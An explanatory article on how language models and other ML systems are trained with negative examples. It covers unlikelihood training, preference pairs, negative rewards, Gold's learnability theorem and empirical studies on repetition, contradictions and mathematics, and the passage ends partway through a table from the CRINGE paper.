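# Negative examples in machine learning: what they teach and where they backfire

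## What is a negative example, and how does a model learn from one?

A negative example is an output or pairing that developers mark as wrong and use in training to make a model less likely to produce it. It might be a search result that does not answer the query, or the chatbot reply that a human rater judged the worse of two. Negative examples supplement the good examples that make up most training data. Developers use them to train search engines, tune chatbots, remove private text that a model has memorised and improve its mathematics. They are hard to use well because the wrong answers closest to right ones, which are often the most useful for training, are also the easiest to mislabel, and training a model to avoid them can make it less likely to give the right answer too.

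Three possible answers to the sum 17 + 25 are 42, which is right, 32, which is a near miss, and "purple", which is absurd. A near miss is a wrong answer that is plausible or almost right. A pupil who forgets to carry the one will write 32.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each candidate token, the model computes a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose our three answers are single tokens and the only candidates, with logits of 2 for 42, 1 for 32 and −3 for "purple". The powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, which total 10.16. So 42 has a probability of 73%, 32 has 27%, and "purple" has about 0.5%.

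A training step changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that produce the logits, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model did. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. Cho (2025) shows in *Machine Learning*, a New York University lecture note, that a step on this loss pushes the right answer's logit up and pushes every option's logit, including the right answer's, down in proportion to its current probability. In the sum, a step of size 1 raises the logit of 42 by 0.27, lowers that of 32 by 0.27 and lowers that of "purple" by 0.005. The new probabilities are 82%, 18% and 0.4%.

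So training on right answers does push wrong ones down, but only as a by-product. The training data contain the line "17 + 25 = 42" and nothing about 32. The push against 32 depends entirely on the probability the model already gave it. The same training step would push down a correct alternative, such as "forty-two", just as strongly if the model had given it the same probability.

The toy version also understates the difficulty, because it moves three logits separately. A real network computes all of them from shared weights, so a step that raises the right answer can also raise similar wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) measured this in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* They took Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, and trained it further on up to 6,615 school science questions with their correct answers. One of the questions asks what a flower can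 become, with "a fruit" as the right answer and "a leaf" among the wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 60% to 66%. The correct answers became more likely, but the plausible wrong ones lost very little probability. Hamdan and Yuret point out that language models are usually trained on negative examples only in the last stage, after they have learned from raw text and then from good responses.

Near misses make up a large share of capable models' errors. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) uses a stricter test than plausibility. It counts a wrong answer to an open question as a near miss if the same model picks the right option when the question becomes multiple choice, in at least three of four orderings of the options. By that test, near misses account for 60% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B (eight billion weights) and 6% of those from Llama-3.2-1B (one billion). The right answer typically ranked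 first or second in the model's internal ranking in near misses, and fourth to eighth in other errors. Suppressing the wrong answer might therefore be enough to produce the right one in a near miss, but in most of the smaller model's errors the right answer doesn't rank that high.

### A warning is not a penalty

Showing a model something with a warning attached does not necessarily teach the model to avoid it. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) tested this with insecure computer code. Models trained on the code with a warning wrote vulnerable programs 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for models trained without the warning, a difference the paper treats as statistically indistinguishable from zero. The baseline was 16.7%.

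The loss in ordinary training rewards a model for predicting whatever text comes next, so training on the sentence "never write 17 + 25 = 32" makes 32 more likely after "17 + 25 =", at least in that setting. An example is negative, in the sense used here, when the training step makes the model less likely to produce it. This definition also excludes prompting. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes methods that put bad examples into the prompt to steer a model away from them. These methods don't change the model's weights, and they are limited by its existing ability to follow instructions.

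### Four routes from a wrong output to a training signal

Developers have four main ways to train a model against negative examples. One uses an embedding space, a kind of map on which the model places similar items close together.

| Route | What it needs | With the sum | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower its probability directly | Labels on unwanted outputs | Make 32 less likely | Repetitive text, removal of private or copyrighted text |
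| Push it away in an embedding space | Pairs that match and pairs that do not | Move 32 away from the question | Search, matching images to captions |
| Rank it below a better response | Two responses and a judgement between them | Put 42 above 32 | Tuning chatbots |
| Give it a negative reward | A checker that can mark any attempt | Score 32 as −1 | Mathematics, programming |

**Lowering the probability.** Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, list tokens that the model should not produce next. They keep the ordinary loss on the correct token and add the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), which falls as the probability p of an unwanted token falls. A cruder method is to minimise log p itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, treat this as the basic form of a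 penalty and identify two weaknesses. First, log p has no lower bound. It is −1.3 when the unwanted answer 32 has a probability of 27%, −4.6 at 1% and −9.2 at 0.01%, so training can keep reducing the loss long after the model has stopped giving that answer. Second, the loss does not determine which answer should receive the probability that 32 loses.

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or more, that represents an item. This example uses only two. Suppose the embedding of the question is (0.8, 0.6), and the embeddings of the answers are (0.6, 0.8) for 42, (1, 0) for 32 and (−0.6, 0.8) for "purple". A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, treated as vectors. These vectors all have length 1, so we can find the cosine by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. The similarity to the question is 0.96 for 42,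 0.80 for 32 and 0 for "purple". Training with a contrastive loss moves the embeddings of matching items closer together and pushes the others apart.

Here 32 is a hard negative, one that the current model scores as similar to, or as likely as, the right answer. Pushing "purple" further from the question achieves little because it is already far away. "Forty-two" would also be close to the question, and if the dataset lists only "42" as a match, training will treat "forty-two" as a hard negative. It would then be a false negative, an example that is labelled wrong but is right or relevant.

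**Ranking.** A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The judgement is relative, so 32 is the negative example when paired with 42 but the preferred response when paired with "purple". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then use its scores as rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a second model, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. Because the loss depends on this relative probability, the absolute probability of either response can drift.

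**Negative reward.** For some tasks a program can check the answer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement. The model writes a full solution, the checker compares the final answer with the known one, and every token in the solution receives the same reward, +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. This reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. If a solution has nine sound steps and a slip in the tenth, every token in it receives −1. A checker that accepts only digits will also produce false negatives when the model writes a correct answer in words, such as "forty-two".

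Zhu and colleagues also work out how a reward changes the logits. When the model produces a wrong token that had probability p, the penalty lowers its logit in proportion to p(1 − p) and raises every other logit in proportion to p times that token's probability. Suppose the model answers 32. A step of size 1 lowers the logit of 32 by 0.20 and raises the logits of 42 by 0.19 and "purple" by about 0.001. The probability of 42 climbs from 73% to 80%, even though the model was never given the right answer. This worked because 42 was already the strongest alternative. If 33 had been the strongest, the same penalty would have raised the logit of 33 the most.

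### Where the wrong answers come from

Training is on-policy when it uses outputs that the current model has just produced, and off-policy when the outputs come from elsewhere or from an older version of the model. Wang and colleagues give DPO, which trains on a fixed collection of pairs, as an example of off-policy training. Their on-policy examples are PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms that sample new responses from the model as it trains.

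The source of the negative examples determines which errors training can correct. A fixed dataset may keep penalising "purple" long after the model has stopped producing it, and contain nothing about the 41 that the model has recently started giving. Fresh samples from the model reflect its current mistakes, but generating and marking them takes extra work.

Sampling also complicates measurement, because a model that fails on one try may succeed on another. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy figure, so Zhu and colleagues follow a standard estimate: generate a larger number of attempts n, count the correct ones c, and work out the chance that a random selection of k includes a correct one. In symbols, for each problem,

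pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

Say the model tries the sum ten times and gets it right twice. Pass@1 is then 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A benchmark score is the average over its problems. Pass@1 measures how reliable a single answer is. At large k (Zhu and colleagues go up to 256), pass@k depends more on whether the model can still reach a right answer at all. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k.

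### The trouble with "negative reinforcement"

In psychology, negative reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent by removing something unpleasant, as when a car stops chiming once the driver buckles up. Making a behaviour rarer by adding something unpleasant is called punishment. Zhu and colleagues use "negative reinforcement" to mean penalising wrong outputs, which a psychologist would call punishment. Their fuller term, negative sample reinforcement (NSR), is a little clearer because "negative" describes the sample. It refers to reinforcement learning that penalises wrong responses without rewarding right ones. Wang and colleagues prefer "negative learning", which covers any training that lowers the likelihood of selected outputs.

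### Early ancestors

The near miss entered the field through Patrick Winston's MIT thesis of 1970, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, whose program learned what an arch is from scenes of toy blocks. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the program stored a description of one real arch, after which a teacher showed it the same blocks with the two uprights touching and told it that this was not an arch. The program added a rule that the uprights must not touch. A second non-arch, in which the uprights did not support the top, led it to make support a requirement. In a 2010 lecture Winston stressed that each near miss differed from the stored description in only one kind of relation, so the program could learn something definite from a single case. The structured perceptron of 2002 did something similar with numerical weights.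 Collins, in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models*, gives the example of a part-of-speech labeller that mislabels "saw" as a noun in "the man saw the dog". The update adds 1 to the weights behind the correct labelling and subtracts 1 from those behind the program's wrong guess, so whatever the two share stays unchanged. Energy-based learning, which Cho presents following a 2006 tutorial by Yann LeCun and colleagues, put such methods into a common form. A model assigns each pairing of input and output an energy, which should be low if the two fit together, and training must lower the energy of right pairings while keeping that of wrong ones high. One version, the margin loss, considers only the wrong answer with the lowest energy, which for the sum is 32 rather than "purple", and requires a minimum gap between its energy and that of the right answer.

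## What can wrong answers teach that right answers cannot?

Wrong answers can show a learner where a category ends. A learner that sees only right answers often can't find that limit, however many it sees, because a guess that is too broad fits them all. E. Mark Gold proved a version of this in 1967, and recent experiments with language models suggest the same. But a wrong answer only rules something out, so the learner still needs another source for the right answer.

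### Why right answers leave the boundary open

Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* treats a language as a set of strings. A learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives one piece of information at a time and names a candidate after each. It succeeds if it eventually names the target and never changes its guess again.

Gold compared two sources of information about a language. A "text" eventually lists every string in the target language, in any order. An "informant" labels every possible string as in or out of the language. According to Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, an informant is enough for learning the context-sensitive languages, a very broad class, while a text is not enough even for the regular languages, a much simpler one.

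To see why, let the strings be the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and let the candidates be every finite set of them plus the set of all of them. The learner sees only members of the target, in an order chosen by an opponent. The opponent shows it 1 again and again. The target might be {1}, so a successful learner must eventually guess {1}. The opponent then adds 2, and repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. Every strategy fails in one of two ways. If the learner at some stage never guesses the set of numbers shown so far, it fails on that finite set. If it always does, the opponent ends up listing every whole number, so the target is the infinite set, and the learner keeps changing its guess forever.

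Labels remove the difficulty. The learner guesses the infinite set until a label shows that some number, say 5, is not in the target. The target must then be finite, so the learner switches to guessing exactly the numbers labelled "in" so far. Eventually these will include every number in the target, and the guess will be correct.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes Gold's general method for labelled data, which works for any list of candidates, even an infinite one. The learner always guesses the first candidate on the list that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target disagrees with it about some string, which the informant eventually presents. With a text, the method cannot rule out a candidate that contains the whole target plus other strings, because no right answer will ever contradict it.

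Some collections of languages avoid this problem, and Dana Angluin identified exactly which ones in 1980. Roughly, each language must have a finite set of telltale strings that do not all appear in any smaller candidate contained within that language. The collection consisting of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on meets this condition, and a learner can eventually identify the target from the smallest number in the text.

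Gold's theorem is often misread. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that it concerns collections of languages, not the complexity of any one language. The theorem also covers every possible learner, including one that treats a sentence's absence as evidence that it isn't in the language. Ordinary training on right answers does something similar when it lowers the probability of everything else.

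Johnson also doubts that the theorem reveals much about children, because in Gold's setting the text can arrive in a perverse order, the learner has no deadline, and the learner must get the language exactly right. The last two objections stand, but the first is weaker than it looks. Kalavasis and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Angluin showing that collections of languages that defeat the learner in Gold's setting still defeat it when the examples are drawn at random from the target language.

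### Writing without errors, and catching them

A chatbot only has to produce valid new sentences, which is easier than identifying the language it is writing in. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any list of infinite languages, a learner can eventually produce such sentences from right examples alone. But to avoid invalid sentences, their algorithm limits itself to less and less of the language as the data accumulate.

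Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid that. They call a generator consistent if it produces only strings in the target language, and say it has breadth if it can produce all the target strings missing from its training data. A model that writes only "I am a language model" is consistent but has no breadth. They prove that if a collection of languages can't be learned from correct examples alone, no generator that writes one token at a time can achieve both. This holds even if the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of strings, provided that it must eventually stop changing. With labelled wrong examples as well as right ones, a generator can achieve both for every list of languages, and its chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

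*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of error rate and breadth, some collection permits that combination but nothing stricter. It is still unknown when a generator can gain breadth by accepting more errors. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) shows that for some collections too large to list, even consistent generation is impossible from right examples alone but possible with unlimited feedback.

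Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, turn from writing to checking. Their detector watches a stream of true statements and can ask whether a given model would produce any particular statement. It must eventually settle on the correct verdict about whether the model ever produces a falsehood. From true statements alone, the detector can succeed only if the collection is one that Gold's learner could identify from a text. (The paper offers the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on as a hopeless case. That is a slip, since the smallest number gives the target away, but it doesn't affect the theorems.)

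When the stream also includes false statements labelled as false, detection is provably always possible. The detector reports a hallucination if the model would produce any statement labelled false, and otherwise reports none. This works because every falsehood the model can produce will eventually appear in the stream.

This detector is a lookup table, so it learns nothing about falsehood in general. It reports no errors until it reaches the exact statement the model gets wrong, and it cannot detect when its verdict has become final. The proof depends on someone eventually labeling every possible statement correctly. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether noisy ones would be enough. Their theoretical setup also leaves out prompts and limits on computing power.

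The theorems also match real systems poorly because they depend only on whether a model can produce a string, not on how often it does. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless developers cut off the unlikely tokens, an ordinary language model can in principle produce any string. It therefore counts as hallucinating from the start under the theorems' definition.

Both groups present their results as theoretical support for training on human feedback. This is a stretch, because they prove that right answers alone leave a gap and that complete, accurate labels would close it. Experiments would have to show whether thousands of noisy human judgements close a useful part of that gap.

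### The effect of a few hundred wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret designed theirs to measure wrong answers separately from right ones. They made two versions of Mistral-7B by training two small add-on modules, which they call heads. The positive head learns from science questions with their right answers. The negative head learns, by the same ordinary training, from the same questions with wrong answers, so it becomes better at predicting mistakes. To choose among the options in a multiple-choice test, they subtract one from the other:

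score = log P₊(answer | question) − log P₋(answer | question),

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities from the positive and negative heads. They call the combination Likra, short for likelihood ratio.

One of their questions asks which substance is a compound. The right answer is "table salt", and a tempting wrong one is "salt water". Suppose the positive head gives table salt a log-probability of −2.0 and salt water −1.8. On its own, it would choose salt water. If the negative head gives them −3.0 and −1.5, subtracting these values from the positive head's gives scores of 1.0 for table salt and −0.3 for salt water, so the combined model chooses table salt.

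With both heads, accuracy reached 81%, compared with 66% after training on right answers alone. Most of the improvement came from increasing the wrong answers from 64 to 128, which takes only eight training updates and added nearly 15 percentage points, while each doubling of the right answers added less than one. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the positive head with the untouched original model, so that all the extra training came from wrong answers, the learning curve looked much the same. They also found large gains with two other models and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a short description continues.

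A few hundred wrong answers about flowers and salt can't contain the facts needed to answer a thousand other questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the original model already contained the knowledge but gave too much probability to wrong answers that sounded right. As evidence, they note that the negative head lowered the probability of right answers that were not in its training data.

Another possible explanation is that the negative head learns to recognise the habits of test writers when they invent wrong options, rather than errors of fact. Hamdan and Yuret don't report running the test with the questions hidden, which would help separate the two explanations. They acknowledge that their two-headed model is hard to use for writing text, so the result is about choosing between answers supplied to the model.

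Learning that one option is wrong on a four-option test leaves three, but in an open question, learning that 17 + 25 is not 32 excludes only one of countless numbers. Excluding 32 is enough only if the right answer is already the model's strongest alternative, as 42 was in the earlier toy model. Training with penalties alone also relies on right answers that the model can already reach.

### Which step was wrong?

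A wrong ten-line solution to a mathematics problem usually contains some correct steps, unlike a wrong multiple-choice answer. In 2024, Setlur, Garg and colleagues showed how much this matters in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder benchmark. They then trained two models with seven billion weights each on up to 128,000 of these problems.

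Training on correct solutions alone brought slow progress. Correct solutions written by the small model itself were about twice as useful as those from the bigger models, but adding more of them for the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the results worse. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to checking only the final answer. A solution can include a useless or mistaken step and still end up right, and a model trained on it learns that step too. To test this, they planted such steps in correct solutions. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that had written the originals.

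In their example, four apples and three pears cost $25, seven apples and six pears cost $49, and the task is to find the price of one apple. The quick way is to double the first equation and subtract the second, which gives $1. A model might instead add the two equations to get 11 apples and 9 pears for $74. This is true, but it doesn't help find the price of an apple, and it often ends in a wrong answer.

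Setlur and colleagues define a step's value, Q, as the model's chance of reaching the right answer when it continues from that step. The step's advantage is the change in Q it causes. Suppose the model solves the fruit problem from the start half the time. If it succeeds in 90% of attempts after doubling the first equation, that step has an advantage of +0.4. If it succeeds in only 20% after adding the equations instead, that step has an advantage of −0.3, even though it contains no error.

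In practice they used a shortcut. They took eight wrong solutions to each problem and looked in each for the first step where the model's attempts to continue from it tended to fail. They cut the solution off after that step, paired it as the rejected response with a correct solution as the preferred one, and trained on the pairs with DPO.

Training on wrong solutions as well as right ones matched the results expected from eight times as many problems with right solutions alone. That gain is modest, because adding problems reduces errors slowly. On the curves that Setlur and colleagues fitted, the error rate is proportional to the number of problems to the power −0.15 on GSM8K and −0.05 on MATH. Eight times as many problems therefore means about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on MATH.

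Ordinary DPO, which pairs whole right solutions with whole wrong ones, was no better than training on right solutions alone. It penalises correct early steps in a failed solution and rewards pointless steps in a successful one. The step-by-step version undid some of that damage, raising accuracy by more than 6% when Setlur and colleagues applied it to the model that had learned the planted steps.

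They studied this unlearning more closely in an artificial task, finding a path through a star-shaped graph. The only hard decision is the first move out from the centre, because after that the model can copy the path from the prompt. Training on right paths led the model to memorise that first move for the graphs in its training data, so it failed on new ones. Step-by-step negatives undid this memorising, but only when training on right paths had stopped early. Once the memorising was thorough, nearly every attempt relied on it, and the negatives did not help.

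It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from making wrong steps less likely. Setlur and colleagues also tried a version that copies only the steps with high advantages, and it too fixed the problem that extra solutions stopped helping. Wrong attempts may be valuable largely because they help measure which steps a solution depends on.

### How plausible should a wrong answer be?

Hamdan and Yuret compared three kinds of wrong answer to the question about compounds: a wrong option from the same question ("salt water"), an answer from a different science question ("reduce the energy requirements"), and an answer from another test ("is playing the piano"). The first kind worked best, with 81% accuracy. Even the piano answers raised accuracy to 70%, from 66% with right answers alone. An answer about a piano carries no information about compounds, so some of the gain probably comes simply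 from subtracting a second model's probabilities. The gap between 70% and 81% is therefore a better estimate of what near misses add than the gap between 66% and 81%.

Since near misses are so useful, it makes sense to generate them deliberately. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* trains a separate model to write wrong solutions that look convincing. This generator receives a reward for mathematical solutions that reach a wrong answer in the proper format, with a bonus if two other models rate the reasoning highly. Correct answers receive little reward, and badly formatted answers lose a point. In one example, the scoring model rated a generated wrong solution at 3.34 and a correct one at 3.21. The generator's mistakes were mostly false facts or misapplied theorems inside an orderly argument, whereas ordinary wrong solutions more often had visible gaps in logic.

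The generated solutions then served as the rejected answers in preference pairs, with each target model's own correct solutions as the preferred answers. The target models had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in science. The averages are recalculated here because the paper divides the sum of seven scores by eight.

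| Target model | Reinforcement learning only | Plus ordinary wrong solutions | Plus plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Using plausible wrong solutions as negative examples gave better results than using ordinary wrong ones on all three models, by between 0.9 and 5 points. Ordinary ones left every model worse off than no negative examples. But the gain from plausible ones over reinforcement learning alone is about half a point, which is hard to tell from noise, and on Qwen2.5-7B three of the seven scores fell. The abstract reports an improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but on the paper's own averages that is the gap to a model further trained to imitate wrong solutions, and the gap to reinforcement learning alone is 0.46.

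So plausibility helps, though less than the headline result suggests, and it brings risks. Training on nearly identical pairs can lower the probability of the right answer along with that of the wrong one. The generator can also produce correct answers by accident. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* tested the effect of this by removing the requirement that generated answers be wrong, so that correct solutions could end up among the rejected ones. Qwen2.5-7B, this time without prior reinforcement learning, averaged 33.3 on the five mathematics benchmarks before training. Properly checked pairs raised its score to 34.5, while the contaminated pairs lowered it to 27.0, a drop about five times as large as the gain.

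## How does unlikelihood training work, and what did it fix?

Unlikelihood training is ordinary language-model training with an added penalty that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. Welleck and colleagues devised it in 2019 to stop models repeating themselves, and it removed more than four-fifths of the repetition while making the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Other researchers then tried the same penalty on insults, contradictions and wrong mathematics, and it worked best when they could identify exactly which tokens to penalize.

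### Stuck on "Portuguese"

Language models of the time often repeated the same words in loops. Given the start of a sentence about a song with lyrics in several languages, Welleck and colleagues' baseline model wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. Loops were common under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. It produced text in which 43% of the short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Sampling at random from the more likely tokens broke up many loops but didn't correct the model's faulty probabilities.

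Welleck and colleagues blamed repetition on the ordinary training loss. The loss falls as the model gives the right token a higher probability, but it takes little account of which token ranks first, and greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token. During training the model also continues only human text, so it gets no practice at continuing text that contains its own mistakes. They treat the success of their penalty as evidence for this diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a penalty on repeats should reduce repeats whatever causes them.

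### Two versions of the penalty

The token-level version runs alongside normal training. At each position the loss is

loss = −log p(right token) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c)),

where the sum covers the unwanted tokens c and α sets the weight of the penalty. A simple rule picks the unwanted tokens: every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the right next one. When the model predicts the last word of "the cat sat on the mat", it pays for any probability it gives to "the", "cat", "sat" or "on". Nobody has to label anything. Common words turn up early in almost every passage, so the rule also discourages their overuse.

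The penalty lowers an unwanted token's logit in proportion to its probability and raises every other logit, including those of other wrong tokens. In the earlier sum, an ordinary training step of size 1 raised the probability of the right answer, 42, from 73% to 82%. Adding the unlikelihood loss on 32, with α set to 1, roughly doubles the change in both answers' logits and raises the probability of 42 to 89% instead.

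This version trains on human text, so it never penalises loops the model writes itself. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level version. They gave the model 50 tokens of real text, let it write 100 more by greedy decoding, and penalised each token that was part of a sequence the continuation had already used. This second stage ran for 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 for the first. About half of those 1,500 updates used the sequence penalty, and the rest used the loss from the first stage.

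They tested both on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were repeats, under greedy decoding and under beam search, which here keeps ten partial continuations and chooses the most probable. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 25 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

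| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Different words used, greedy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | .442 | .523 | 10,800 | 25.64 |
| With token penalty | .283 | .336 | 13,200 | 26.91 |
| With sequence penalty | .137 | .019 | 13,100 | 25.42 |
| With both | .058 | .013 | 15,400 | 26.72 |
| Human text | .006 | .006 | 19,800 | – |

On its own, the brief second stage removed over two-thirds of the repeats under greedy decoding and nearly all of them under beam search, and it slightly improved perplexity. The rise in perplexity came from the token penalty. The sequence penalty also took little training to add to an existing model, and it cut repeats in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from .506 to .042.

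Human judges ranked the models similarly. Crowdworkers read two continuations and chose the more natural one. They preferred the model with both penalties to the baseline 82% of the time, and the model with only the sequence penalty 71% of the time. They preferred the model with only the token penalty 57% of the time, which was not statistically significant. All these models used beam search, the setting in which the baseline repeated itself most.

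The comparison with two other remedies, nucleus sampling and beam blocking, was closer. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of tokens that together hold, in this case, 90% of the probability. Beam blocking forbids any four-word sequence from appearing twice. Crowdworkers preferred unlikelihood training to nucleus sampling 59% of the time and to beam blocking 60% of the time, but neither result was statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it 83% and 74% of the time, and both results were significant. The paper's claim to beat the best decoding methods of the day therefore depends on the language researchers' judgements.

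### How hard should a penalty push?

The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), is one of three natural ways to penalise an answer with probability p. The others are to minimise log p or p itself. The three differ in how hard they push down the answer's logit. The derivative of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), so minimising p pushes the logit down with that strength. By the chain rule, minimising log p divides this by p, leaving 1 − p, and minimising −log(1 − p) divides it by 1 − p, leaving p.

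| What training minimises | Push on the logit | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| −log(1 − p), the unlikelihood loss | p | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| p | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

Minimising log p pushes hardest when the mistake is already very unlikely, and log p has no lower bound. The unlikelihood loss and p both have a lower bound of zero, which they approach as the mistake becomes rare, so their push fades. These two differ most when the model is confident in the mistake. At a probability of 0.9, the unlikelihood loss pushes ten times as hard as minimising p, which has little effect there because a small change in the logit of a near-certain answer barely changes its probability.

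The log p penalty is much safer when the bad answers are sampled from the model than when they come from a fixed list. Suppose the model gives 32 a probability of 1%, and developers apply the penalty only when it actually answers 32. In 1,000 attempts that happens about ten times. Each time the push is 0.99, so the average over all 1,000 attempts is 0.0099, the same as from minimising p. In general, a push of 1 − p that happens with probability p averages p(1 − p), which shrinks as the answer becomes rare. With a fixed list, the full push of 1 − p applies every time the answer is used in training, however unlikely the model is to give it.

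He and Glass (2019) had used log p in this way a few months before the unlikelihood paper, in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*. They wanted to minimise the expected number of bad replies, and showed that this amounts to penalising log p on bad replies that the model itself produces. One of their experiments, though, used a fixed list of 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid". They searched for inputs likely to make a chatbot produce each sentence, then penalised the sentence until its probability fell below a threshold, a stopping rule that took the place of the missing factor.

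The training carried over to sentences outside the list. Among 500 similar but unseen malicious sentences, the share that the search could trigger fell from 12.6% to 2% for a chatbot trained on technical-support chats, and from 27.6% to 13.4% for one trained on telephone conversations. Adding 2,000 paraphrases to the list lowered the shares to zero and 2.6%, respectively.

### Innocent tokens

He and Glass also ran into a problem that has affected the method ever since. A penalty on "i hate you" applies to all three words, and because "i" and "you" appear in many of the listed sentences, both became improbable even in harmless text. He and Glass fixed this by exempting six common words and the end-of-sentence marker, so that only "hate" was penalized.

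In a second experiment, He and Glass penalised stock replies such as "i don't know". Every stock reply ends with the end marker, so the model learned to avoid ending its sentences and rambled ungrammatically. Exempting the marker from the penalty made replies extremely short, so they gave it a tenth of the normal penalty. The most common reply's share of the model's output then fell from 37% to 12%, close to the 10% in human conversation.

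Rules against repetition also penalize legitimate repeats, which are common. Welleck and colleagues found that 49% of the words in human text had already appeared in the previous 128 words. Their token-level rule exempts the actual next word, so it doesn't directly penalize a correct repeat, but it does penalize an earlier name that would also have fit if the writer used a different word. The sequence-level rule has no human text to compare with and exempts nothing. It penalizes a refrain, a legal formula or the second mention of "the University of California, Berkeley" in the same way as a loop. This matters little for text like Wikipedia, where legitimate repeats make up 0.6% of four-word sequences, but computer code and algebra contain far more repetition.

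The problem is worse when a model must reuse words from a source. In *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied chatbots that receive a passage of facts to draw on. About 48% of the words in human replies came from the passage, compared with 82% for one widely used model. The chatbots copied too much, but penalising every word of the passage would have stopped them from using the facts at all. Yang and colleagues therefore penalised only the passage word that the model rated most likely at each step. They also mention a concern that a heavy penalty can lower the probability of the right token.

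How often a reply occurs is also a poor guide to how dull it is. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, point out that penalizing common replies misses rare ones that are dull and encourages rare ones that are meaningless.

### From rules to labels

People can label faults that no simple rule will detect. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the unlikelihood loss to contradictions, using an existing set of sentence pairs labelled as consistent, unrelated or contradictory. They trained a chatbot normally on the consistent and unrelated pairs, and penalized it for every word of the second sentence in each contradictory pair.

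Before this training, the chatbot gave contradictions a higher probability than unrelated remarks, with a perplexity of 12.5 against 36.7 (lower means more probable). Contradictions tend to reuse the words of the sentence they contradict, as "I love running" does after "I do not like running". The chatbot gave an unrelated remark a higher probability than a contradiction only 18% of the time. After training it did so 78% of the time, and the perplexity of contradictions had risen to 248.9. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The gain was smaller in full conversations, where the share rose from 37% to 70%.

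These tests measured how the model ranked sentences that someone else had written, whereas a later comparison looked at what models wrote themselves. In *The CRINGE Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained a 400-million-weight chatbot on labelled contradictions and, separately, on labelled toxic comments. A separate classifier then judged the replies.

| Training | Safe replies to toxic messages | Replies without contradictions |
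|---|---|---|
| No negative examples | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood loss | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
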